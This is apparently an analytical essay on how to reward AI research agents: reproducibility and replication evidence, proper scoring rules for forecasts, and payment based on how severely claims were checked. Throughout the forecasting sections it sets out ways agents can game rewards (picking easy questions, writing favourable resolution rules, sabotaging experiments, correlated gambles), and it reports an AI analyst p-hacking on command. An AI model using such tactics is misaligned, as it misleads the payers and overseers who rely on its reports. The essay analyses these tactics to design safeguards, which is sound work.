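Nobody re-ran the analyses for that table. *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review of the field, describes a later study that re-ran the analyses in 25 articles with data badges. The researchers reproduced the numbers in nine articles on their own and in six more with the authors' help. They could not fully reproduce the other ten, mainly because the papers described their methods unclearly.

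Sharing code as well as data makes papers much easier to reproduce. Miske and colleagues exactly reproduced 75% of papers when they had both data and code, and for most of the papers they only had to run the program. They exactly reproduced 43% when they had only the data, and 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

The results also show that two payment rules can treat the same work very differently. About 104 of the 600 papers reproduced to within 15% of the original effect, so a rule that required a successful reproduction would have paid for about 17% of them. Survival reward, which pays for any paper that hasn't failed a test, would have paid for about 93%, since only around 40 failed. Many of the untested papers were presumably sound, but nobody could tell which.

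AI agents should have less trouble sharing files than people do, because their tools can save every file automatically. But a working script is weaker evidence if an agent can easily write one to fit the result, as audits of AI-written papers have found.

### Whether the results were more reliable

Reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data. A robustness check runs a different reasonable analysis on the same data. Replication studies the same question with new data, so it is the hardest of the three to prepare for.

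Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced more than 85% of the claims they tested from 110 articles in leading journals. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, calls this a huge jump from SCORE's result of just over half, and notes that the 110 articles date from 2022–23, after many journals had tightened their rules. But SCORE covered more fields, and it exactly reproduced about 66% of the papers it tested in economics and political science, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

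Code that reproduces a paper's results can still contain errors. An earlier version of Brodeur's study reported coding errors in about 25% of the studies it examined, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics*, 2024).

Brodeur and colleagues also tried other analyses, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Robustness did not correlate with whether data were available. More experienced teams found less robustness, which suggests that a robustness check's chance of detecting a problem depends a good deal on who runs it.

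The largest recent source on replication is another SCORE study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). It repeated work from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. For 49.3% of the papers, the replications found a significant effect in the original direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

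The fields with the highest rates of reproduction did not have the highest rates of replication, according to *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a SCORE preprint. Economics had the lowest estimated rate of replication (43%) and nearly the highest rate of reproduction (70%), while education had the highest rate of replication (63%) and the lowest rate of reproduction (25%). The education figures rest on very few papers, and the differences in replication between fields could be due to chance. But across individual claims, too, the correlations between reproduction, robustness and replication were weak, at 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23.

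Requirements to share data and code seem to increase sharing, and papers with shared code are easier to reproduce. It is still unknown whether the findings have become more reliable. Saunders also notes that it is unknown whether replication has improved since the rules changed.

### Integrity and scientific worth

AI systems could apply such checks to every paper a journal receives. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that they should do so only for some purposes. She separates two uses of an automated check.

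Integrity filtering checks whether work is what it is presented as. The code should produce the reported numbers, the references should exist, and the text should not be plagiarised. Passing these checks is necessary for good work but not sufficient. Epistemic filtering judges the quality of the science from signs a machine can detect, such as whether a result survives other analyses or whether the authors fixed their plan in advance.

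Hullman examined 23 recent papers on using AI to evaluate science. She found that the papers often showed that a machine could detect some sign of quality, then proposed using that sign to rank or reject papers without showing that it identified better science. Lee (2026), a philosopher at the University of Washington, similarly warns that scientists have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't fit. The weak correlations in SCORE support both arguments, since they show that a successful reproduction is little evidence that a finding will replicate.

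Some researchers want authors to check robustness by reporting a "multiverse", meaning the results of every reasonable way to analyse the data. Hullman argues that the share of analyses supporting a claim should not be treated as the probability that the claim is true, because the analyses are not a random sample. Somebody chose them, and experts disagree about which ones to include.

Suppose a claim holds in eight of ten analyses, and all eight use the same faulty measure. If the author adds ten more analyses with that measure, support rises from 80% to 90%, though nobody has learned anything about the claim. An AI system can produce such additions with almost no effort. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which, once AI has made analyses easy to run, an economics paper that now reports about 50 checks would need roughly 7,000 to give the same protection against false findings.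 Reviewers would then have far more results to interpret but no better theory for interpreting them.

Replication rates depend on how researchers define a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Hullman adds that even a precisely known rate would not settle whether a claim is true. If some of a model's test questions were in its training data, it may beat its rivals every time someone repeats the test, even if it is no better than they are. A real improvement can also fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to show it reliably. Tyner and colleagues agree that one replication neither proves nor refutes a claim, and that a replication can share the flaws of the original design.

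**Preregistration.** Here, researchers file a timestamped plan of their analysis before they collect data. The plan addresses a real problem. If there is no effect and a researcher tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With a plan on file, readers can see which analysis the researcher meant to rely on and what the researcher left out. Kidwell and colleagues had planned to ask authors for unshared data, but reported postponing this part of the study.

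A preregistered plan offers no protection if nobody reads it. Hullman cites a study of 201 articles in PLOS journals, which found that only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. An AI reviewer could compare the plan with the paper every time. But Hullman opposes making preregistration a condition of acceptance. Choosing an analysis after seeing the data can be valid if the reported error rate accounts for the choice, and there are ways other than preregistration to correct for it. A strict rule would also penalise exploratory research. Much of the progress in machine learning comes from building benchmarks and studying errors, which researchers often can't plan in advance.

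Hullman thinks authors will be able to game any automated reviewer, because they will put more effort into whatever it measures and less into the rest. She wants developers to specify what aspect of quality a signal is supposed to reveal, what decision it should affect and when it would mislead. For example, a robustness filter might have discouraged early work on language models, because the gains from that work were uneven across tests.

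### The advocates' reply

The best reply is that reviewers already rely on poor signals. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, made this argument in an interview with Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*. People judge a finding largely by whether a journal has published it, and paper mills exploit this by inventing papers and selling authorship. Nosek argues that fakes would be much harder to produce if researchers normally had to show their plans, data and code.

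AI makes this argument stronger. Hullman herself describes an experiment in which researchers told an AI analyst, in capital letters, to support a hypothesis. The AI responded with aggressive p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. A robustness check is an obvious way to find out whether an agent has done this.

Hullman's own calculations also give the advocates some support, because they show that a signal can improve a particular decision even if it is useless as a general mark of quality. She used a statistical model of psychology studies to estimate how much a replication result or a significant p-value would help a reviewer. Neither would help the reviewer decide whether an effect was in the reported direction, but both would help the reviewer judge whether it stood out from the noise.

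An essay from the think tank IFP proposes a large system of checks. One AI agent would extract a paper's results, another would run the code, a third would look for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth would test how far the results depend on the choice of analysis. Each part of the work would get a green, amber or red badge. The pilot would cost $10 million over three years and cover 15,000 papers, or about $670 per paper. From the third year, US science agencies would require badges before giving or extending grants.

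Some of the checking can already be automated. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow that retrieves a paper's materials, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. Xu and Yang applied it to a sample of 384 political science studies. Predicting which findings will replicate is harder. Human experts in SCORE predicted correctly about 76–78% of the time. Nosek told Brown that AI systems did terribly in the first round of a later competition but came close to human performance in the second.

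Hullman accepts integrity filtering, which would make up most of IFP's system. Her objection applies mainly to the fourth agent, and it matters most once a grant depends on the badge. Nosek also opposes treating good practices as an all-or-nothing checklist. In criticizing a 2025 US executive order on scientific standards for doing this, he warned that almost no research would meet every item.

A developer who trains research agents could therefore give no reward when the code doesn't reproduce the reported number, and use robustness and replication results only to adjust the reward. Exploratory work could then still earn some reward, but agents would still learn to prefer questions whose answers look stable under the particular tests the developer runs.

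## Paying for precise predictions

Journals that check data and code check finished work. A payer can also ask researchers to forecast an experiment's result and pay them according to how close their forecasts come.

### From a claim to a scored forecast

Nobody can score a forecast until it has four parts:

- an outcome, named closely enough that it either happens or doesn't
- a date by which it must happen
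- a resolution rule, which says what evidence will settle the question and who will decide
- a probability

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) generates hundreds of such questions a day to train AI agents. One question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F. The system records which website will publish the answer and when it is expected, and the agent supplies the probability.

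The usual way to score the answer is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, so developers use its negative as the reward:

R = −(p − y)²

A forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't.

### Why the quadratic score rewards honesty

Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability q but is free to state any p. Its expected reward is

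−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent states. The term before it is zero when p = q and negative otherwise, so the agent does best by stating what it believes. If it believes 0.8 and states 0.99, it loses 0.19², or about 0.036, on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest forecast is the only one that maximises the expected score.

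Simpler rewards don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, an agent that believed the probability was 0.8 would do best by stating 1. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives an agent no reason to admit doubt, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained on it will be overconfident.

Honest forecasts score better only on average, though. An agent that states 0.99 when the true probability is 0.8 will beat an honest one on four questions out of five and lose heavily on the fifth. The honest agent's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 70 independent questions. A research agent that makes a handful of forecasts a year could therefore exaggerate for a long time before anyone could tell from its scores.

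### The baseline decides who gets paid

A payer will usually want to pay for improvement over some baseline forecast b, such as what people already thought. An honest agent's expected gain over the baseline is

−q(1 − q) − [−(b − q)² − q(1 − q)] = (q − b)²

If the agent correctly assigns a probability of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.5, the gain is 0.09. If it correctly assigns 0.99 and a careless payer has left the baseline at 0.5, the gain is 0.24. The second forecast earns more than twice as much, even if everyone in the field already knew the answer. An agent therefore earns most by looking for badly set baselines, which may have little to do with discovering anything new.

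Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, shows that a forecaster can earn a substantial score by knowing only how often similar events happen. Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions and raised its score on a set of Metaculus tournament questions from 38.6 to 45.8. On this scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Answering 18.8% every time, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scores 22.3, nearly half of the trained model's score.

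### Training on real outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date when betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw the questions in date order and only once each, because on a second pass it could have learned the answers.

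They started with 10,000 questions and later added 100,000 that software had generated. They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its forecasts for each. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
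| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved the model's forecasts, but the market's were still much better. With the market price as the baseline, the trained model would have lost 0.039 per question on average. But in a simulation where it bet one share on every question, it made $52, compared with $39 for o1. Its forecasts apparently contained some information that the prices lacked. A payer could therefore judge the same forecasts worth paying for or not, depending on the payment rule.

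A proper score can also stop being proper inside the training algorithm. The common algorithm GRPO has the model answer each question several times and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. The standard version then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. When Turtel and colleagues used this version without other safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

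*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose the model believes an event has a probability of 0.9, and its answers cluster around 0.9. If the event happens, the rewards are close together, so the division magnifies their differences. If it doesn't, the rewards are further apart, and the division shrinks those differences. Rare, heavily penalised misses then count for too little. By the paper's formula, training would push this model's answers towards about 0.99.

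*AlphaBet* leaves out the division and also trains the model to find its own evidence. The agent searches a dated news archive and forecasts the same event on several dates, so 1,028 events yield 3,965 tasks. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark, where giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. These scores are higher than those in the table because many of the questions have more than two possible answers.

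In another test, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026, *Future-as-Label*) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 generated questions using the log score, which is also strictly proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. On 293 Metaculus questions written by people, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times larger without this training scored 0.211.

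The evidence that models can learn to forecast from outcomes is therefore fairly good. But these questions are mostly about politics, business and other public events, which get far more news coverage than a typical research question.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked language models to predict which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Off-the-shelf GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers, it got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right.

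They also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. The system got 64.4% right, and a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. On unpublished ideas, which could not have leaked into the training data, the system scored 63.6%. This is probably a better guide than 77% to how it would do on an agent's new ideas, though it comes from only 35 ideas.

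*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of how large a gain an idea produces, rather than only which idea wins. It collected 2,653 experiments that changed how a model was trained or run, averaging about 65 GPU-hours each. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the results of experiments it hadn't seen. The correlation between its ranking and the true ranking averaged 0.51 across five research settings, and rose to 0.77 when Claude could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting. When Claude had to choose three of 16 candidates to run, it could lose some of the available gain by missing the best one. Access to the records reduced that loss by an average of 58%.

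Records from other settings can mislead a cruder forecaster. One candidate change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had helped elsewhere, so a statistical method that copies the results of the most similar past cases predicted an improvement of 0.018. But the model already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude, without reading any records, had predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

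Results outside AI are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict 405 experimental results in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20% of the time, whether or not they were confident. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they thought least predictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. Like the people who forecast which studies would replicate, those experts could give a payer useful probabilities, but those models could not.

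### One claim, three predictions

Suppose an agent claims that "method A makes models more honest". The agent could turn this claim into any of the following predictions, all due by March 31.

| Prediction | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| 1. Somebody will report a test in which method A made a model more honest. | Which test and model, how large the effect is, and how many tests went the other way |
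| 2. Model M will score higher on a named honesty benchmark with method A than without it. | Whether the gain is more than luck, and whether the model just refuses more questions |
| 3. On 1,000 new questions from an outside laboratory, method A will cut the share of answers that model M knows to be false by at least ten percentage points, averaged over five training runs, while M still answers at least 95% as many questions. | Whether M is as honest when nobody is testing it, whether the method works on larger models, and why it works |

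The third version still needs a rule for what M "knows". The laboratory could ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with pressure to lie, and count the answers that change from true to false. It should also specify that a missing result counts as "no".

Suppose the agent correctly assigns these predictions probabilities of 0.97, 0.8 and 0.6. A careful payer sets the baseline for each prediction at the probability that it would hold for an ordinary method, instead of using 0.5 for all three.

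| Prediction | Agent's belief | Gain with a careless baseline | Careful baseline | Gain with the careful baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

With the careless baseline, the vaguest prediction earns the most, which is the same fault as in survival reward. A proper score makes the agent report its probability honestly but gives it no incentive to make a precise prediction. That incentive has to come from the baseline, and somebody who knows the field has to set it.

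### How an agent can game the score

An agent that picks its own questions can pick easy ones. It could forecast that each of a hundred hopeless methods will fail and earn about 0.24 for each against a baseline of 0.5. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which describes another forecasting agent, uses only questions chosen by the developers, with a market price between 0.10 and 0.90 and at least $5,000 traded. Using the market price as the baseline is a stronger safeguard, because an agent that merely copies the price gains nothing. Agents could do this if given access to the price, and Han and colleagues let theirs look at prediction markets while searching. But hardly any research claims have a market, so the payer would need some other baseline, such as a forecast from a separate model.

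Agents can also avoid hard questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models to give an answer and their confidence in it. Adding a bonus for correct answers to the Brier reward made the model more accurate without worsening its Brier score, and the model replied "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

**Favourable resolution rules.** If the agent writes the rule for resolving a prediction, it can word the rule so that it can be read in the agent's favour. Even honest readers get rules wrong. When Wen and colleagues had people check their data, the most common error was about which direction counted as winning. For example, a high rate of successful attacks is a good result in a paper about attacks but a bad one in a paper about defences.

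A rule about which questions count can also exclude more failures than successes. Suppose an experiment has a 0.6 chance of success, and the question counts only if a laboratory publishes the result. Laboratories publish every success but only a quarter of failures. Among the questions that count, 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, will be successes. The agent can beat a baseline of 0.6 by predicting 0.86, without knowing anything about the experiment.

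The remedy is to have someone else write the rule, including what happens if no result appears. In the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues, a separate model decided each outcome from later news without seeing the forecasts. The model could make mistakes, but the forecasts could not bias its decisions.

**Influencing the outcome.** An honest agent's expected reward is −q(1 − q), which is −0.25 when q is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. An agent that can control the outcome can therefore gain up to 0.25 by making either result certain. For example, if it has forecast that method A will fail, it can run the experiment with bad settings.

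Proper scores don't prevent this, because the proof that they reward honesty assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation and constructed a simple class of scores that avoids it in a model with audits. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that scores for yes-or-no questions can bring forecasts as close to honest as the payer wants if the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. For experiments, a simpler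 safeguard is to have someone else run them without seeing the forecast.

**Correlated forecasts.** *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 that must answer many questions about US politics in 2025. Most of the answers depend on who wins the 2024 election, which the forecaster rates at even odds. If it picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain, it will look exceptionally accurate half the time.

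If each question depended only on who won, this gamble would score −0.5 per question on average, while honest answers would score −0.25. It is therefore a bad strategy for an agent rewarded for its average score, but a good one when only the top scorer gets a prize. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) criticised Metaculus tournaments for encouraging forecasters to distort their probabilities in this way. A developer who keeps the best of several agents creates the same incentive. If eight agents each pick a winner at random, the chance that at least one is right is over 99%, and that agent will outscore every honest one.

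An agent can also submit one safe forecast in a hundred wordings and collect a hundred payments. Han and colleagues' system makes this harder by grouping similar questions and keeping one from each group, which helps cut about 2,000 questions a day to 500. A payer who lets agents write their own questions would need a similar step, and should pay per event rather than per forecast.

### When the answer comes too late

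Agents learn slowly if each reward takes months to arrive. Han and colleagues avoid most of the wait by asking about the next day. Their system stores each forecast with the steps that led to it, looks up the answer the following evening, and then trains the model. An average of 35.65% of the questions had no answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Some of these questions were about events that had been postponed or cancelled, so the model got less practice at predicting postponements and cancellations. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses generated questions that resolve within three to seven days.

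Most developers train on events that happened after the model's training data ends. The outcomes are already known, so the reward is immediate, but the answer can leak. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a developer uses it in 2025 because it has already resolved, the answer must be "no", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one dataset they examined were trivial for similar reasons. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues reduced the problem by testing only on questions that had been due to close before they built the dataset.

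An agent can learn general forecasting skill from past events, but they can't show whether a new claim is true. If an agent has just invented method A, somebody has to try it. Getting a benchmark score takes hours or days, and a replication by another group may take a year or more. Nobody can yet test whether the method will work on models two generations from now, and by the time someone can, the developer will probably have replaced the agent that made the forecast.

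Rewarding an agent on an early proxy, such as the current market price, changes what it tries to predict. For example, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* reports that stable training was easier on Polymarket prices, because they are less random than outcomes, but that the developer switched to real outcomes because prices introduced limits and biases. If the reward is −(p − m)², where m is the market price, the best answer is m. An agent that has good reason to believe 0.9 when the market price is 0.6 loses 0.09 by answering honestly. The reward therefore trains the agent to predict what traders think and penalizes well-founded disagreement with the market, which is the information the payer most wants.

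A model that predicts research results is another possible proxy. Wen and colleagues suggest using theirs as a reward for agents that propose ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar proposal but has not yet measured how well it works. When Wen and colleagues tested their system for bias toward superficial features, the names of famous laboratories didn't affect its predictions, but it slightly favoured longer, more complicated ideas. An agent trained against it would be rewarded for exploiting that bias and any others the tests missed.

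The payer can correct for this by running some of the experiments. Suppose it pays the predicted result for every idea, tests a random tenth of them, and for those adds ten times the difference between the real result and the predicted one. The expected payment is then the real result, so an agent gains nothing on average by fooling the predictor. This makes payments vary more, so the payer still has to run enough experiments to keep the variation manageable. The method doesn't work for claims that will take years to resolve, because the payer has no real results to sample.

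## Weighting survival by how much checking a claim received

A payer who can't wait years for an outcome can still consider how hard people have tried to refute a claim. If three good reviewers looked for a fatal error and found none, the claim deserves more reward than one that nobody checked. To work out how much more, the payer needs the detection probability of each check and a prior, the estimated probability before any checks that the claim is true.

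### From survival to belief, and from belief to payment

Call the prior p and the detection probability d, and assume again that checks never refute a true claim. A false claim survives n independent checks with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so the probability that a surviving claim is true is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ)

For a claim that starts at 0.5, this gives:

| Checks survived | Belief afterwards | Rise over the prior |
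|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| One with d = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| One with d = 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Three independent checks with d = 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Three checks with d = 0.6 that share every blind spot | 0.71 | 0.21 |

If three reviewers share every blind spot, the second and third can't find any errors that the first missed, so the payer should count all three as one reviewer.

The payer can use the rise over the prior as the payment. Write D for 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the checks would expose the claim if it were false. Multiplying the rise by the claim's chance of surviving gives the average payment:

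p(1 − p)D

Doubling D doubles the average reward, so authors have a reason to invite strict reviewers. Claims that everybody already believes earn little, because 1 − p is small. In the earlier example, the average reward is 0.216 for the precise claim and 0.0105 for the vague one.

This rule still pays for false claims that slip through. With a prior of 0.5 and one check at d = 0.6, a false claim has a 40% chance of earning 0.21, which is about 0.09 on average. An agent that can write false claims at almost no cost could submit thousands of them. To prevent this, the payer can deduct p whenever a check refutes a claim. If the agent's claims are really true with probability q, its average payment becomes

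p(q − p)D / (p + (1 − p)(1 − D))

This is positive only if q is greater than p, so the agent profits only from claims that are more likely to be true than the payer assumed. The agent now loses 0.21 on average on a claim it knows to be false. As with forecasts, someone other than the agent has to set the baseline.

### Popper's severe test and Mayo's

Philosophers of science call a test severe if passing it counts strongly in a claim's favor, but they disagree about what makes a test severe. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (Rubin, 2025) compares Popper's account with Deborah Mayo's.

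Popper's measure compares how probable the evidence e is with and without the hypothesis h, given background knowledge b:

severity = p(e | h, b) / p(e | b)

Eddington's observations score highly because relativity predicted them and they would have been improbable without it. Mayo looks at the whole procedure that produced the evidence. She holds that a hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed, or passed less well, had it been false.

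The two accounts give different results when an agent runs 20 analyses and reports the one that worked. Popper's ratio depends only on the stated evidence, hypothesis and background, so the other 19 analyses don't change it. But they lower Mayo's severity for the reported test from 0.95 to 0.36. As in the preregistration example, a false hypothesis has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate.

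The payment rule follows Mayo, because D is the chance that the checking would have exposed a false claim. The formula also contains Popper's ratio, since the belief in a claim after it survives checking is the prior multiplied by that ratio. But a payer who calculated the ratio from the reported checks alone would reward an author who commissioned ten reviews and reported only the most favorable. Neither philosopher would accept the whole formula, because Mayo judges a test by its error rates without assigning the hypothesis a prior, and Popper did not think a well-corroborated theory was probably true.

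Popper also wanted the evidence to have a probability well below one half on background knowledge alone. Since a true claim always survives, its survival can be that improbable only if people doubted the claim to begin with. The payment rule partly reflects this. Surviving the three strong checks raises a claim with a prior of 0.1 to 0.63, a gain of 0.53, while a claim that started at 0.5 gains 0.44.

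Popper did not worry much about researchers who favour their own theories, because he expected their colleagues or, if not them, the next generation to be eager to criticise those theories. Rewarding claims for surviving goes wrong when nobody is eager to criticise them. In that case, Mayo's account suits a payer better, because under it the payer must find out what checking took place.

Even then, the payer may not be able to calculate the severity. Rubin argues that if researchers may depart from a preregistered plan, the test's error rate rises by an unknown amount. Likewise, d is unknown when a reviewer can change the procedure halfway through.

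### Estimating detection probability

Testing a reviewer with planted errors is called error seeding. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20, the estimate of d is 12/20 = 0.6. With only twenty errors, the true value could easily be between 0.4 and 0.8. After three independent checks, the belief could then be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.99.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- **Planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.** Litvak's first batch was so basic that the models caught them straight away, and he had to delete text from the papers to make harder ones. Either batch would have produced a figure for d, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.
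- **The reviewer can't look up the answers.** *Beyond Imitation* (2026) planted contradictions in manuscripts, partly because a web search would not directly reveal them, but it concedes that its benchmark can still be exploited. A reviewer that found the original paper online could compare the two versions.
- **The test papers have a realistic number of errors.** Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that AI reviewers catch a smaller share when a paper has more than one.
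- **A false claim has an error to find.** A careful study can reach a false conclusion because its sample was unlucky. No reviewer can find a mistake in such a paper, so error seeding overstates the chance of exposing a false claim.

According to *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark called SPOT takes its errors from published papers with corrections or retractions. These errors are real rather than artificial, but somebody had to notice them first, so SPOT can't include errors that everyone has missed.

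A payer can also estimate d without planting anything, by comparing two reviewers who read the same paper separately. Say one finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The reviewer with 8 found 4 of the other's 10, which suggests a detection probability of 0.4. If 8 errors are 40% of the total, the total is

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together they found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14, so about 6 remain. This method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

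With so few errors, the estimate is very sensitive to luck. If the reviewers had found one more error in common, the estimated total would fall from 20 to 16, and with one fewer it would rise to about 27. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If four of the errors that only the first reviewer reported weren't errors, the estimate should have been 6 × 8 / 4 = 12.

The method also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other reviewer found it. This is usually false, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. For example, a paper might have 10 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 5% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 9 errors, with 6 or 7 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 13 when there are 30. If the reviewers have different specialities, the estimate will be too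 high, because their lists hardly overlap even if together they have found nearly everything.

Litvak considers correcting separately for each type of error that is hard to catch. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type, the payer can multiply the number found by ten. This fails for types that no reviewer catches, because the number found is zero.

### How well AI reviewers find planted errors

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of errors that AI reviewers caught varied widely. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors that undermine a paper's key claims, producing 713 pairs of papers and errors. These are the errors a payer most needs a reviewer to catch. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspect passages. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested AI reviewers on economic studies of government policies. By February 2026 the best models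 found five in six errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models 18 months earlier. In July one model found 99%.

| Study | Papers | Best reviewer | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* | Peer-reviewed papers | GPT-5 | 39.1% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |
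| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Policy evaluation | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |

The studies used different papers and errors, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from better models. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's own series suggests fast progress, but their 99% applies only to papers with a single error of a type listed in their codebook, which they don't claim is complete. If a fifth of false claims are false for reasons outside the codebook, and the reviewer catches none of those, its overall detection probability is 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79. A claim with a 0.5 prior probability of being true then rises to 0.83 if it passes review, instead of 0.99. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the reviewers' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a person should take over.

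How the payer sets up the reviewer also matters a great deal. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to referee the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Surviving GPT-5.5's review would raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.72, and surviving Gemini's would raise it only to 0.53. With detailed instructions, Gemini found 37.3%. A payer therefore can't estimate d well without knowing which model reviewed the paper and what instructions it was given.

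A reviewer may not use the tools it is given. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers a manuscript cited but never did, and it caught 26.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a system built by the same researchers, has to read the cited papers and caught 46.7%. This advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, apparently because the models' training had already covered the literature.

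The study also counted false alarms on papers with no planted errors. For most systems, a panel of AI judges and automatic checks rejected fewer than 10% of the reviewer's objections as clearly false. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A payer who treated every objection as a refutation would punish a lot of correct mathematics.

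### Paying people to look for errors

Scientists rarely earn anything for checking claims. The psychologist Malte Elson started the programme Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR) at the University of Bern with Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan. They modelled it on bug bounties, which software companies pay to people who report security flaws.

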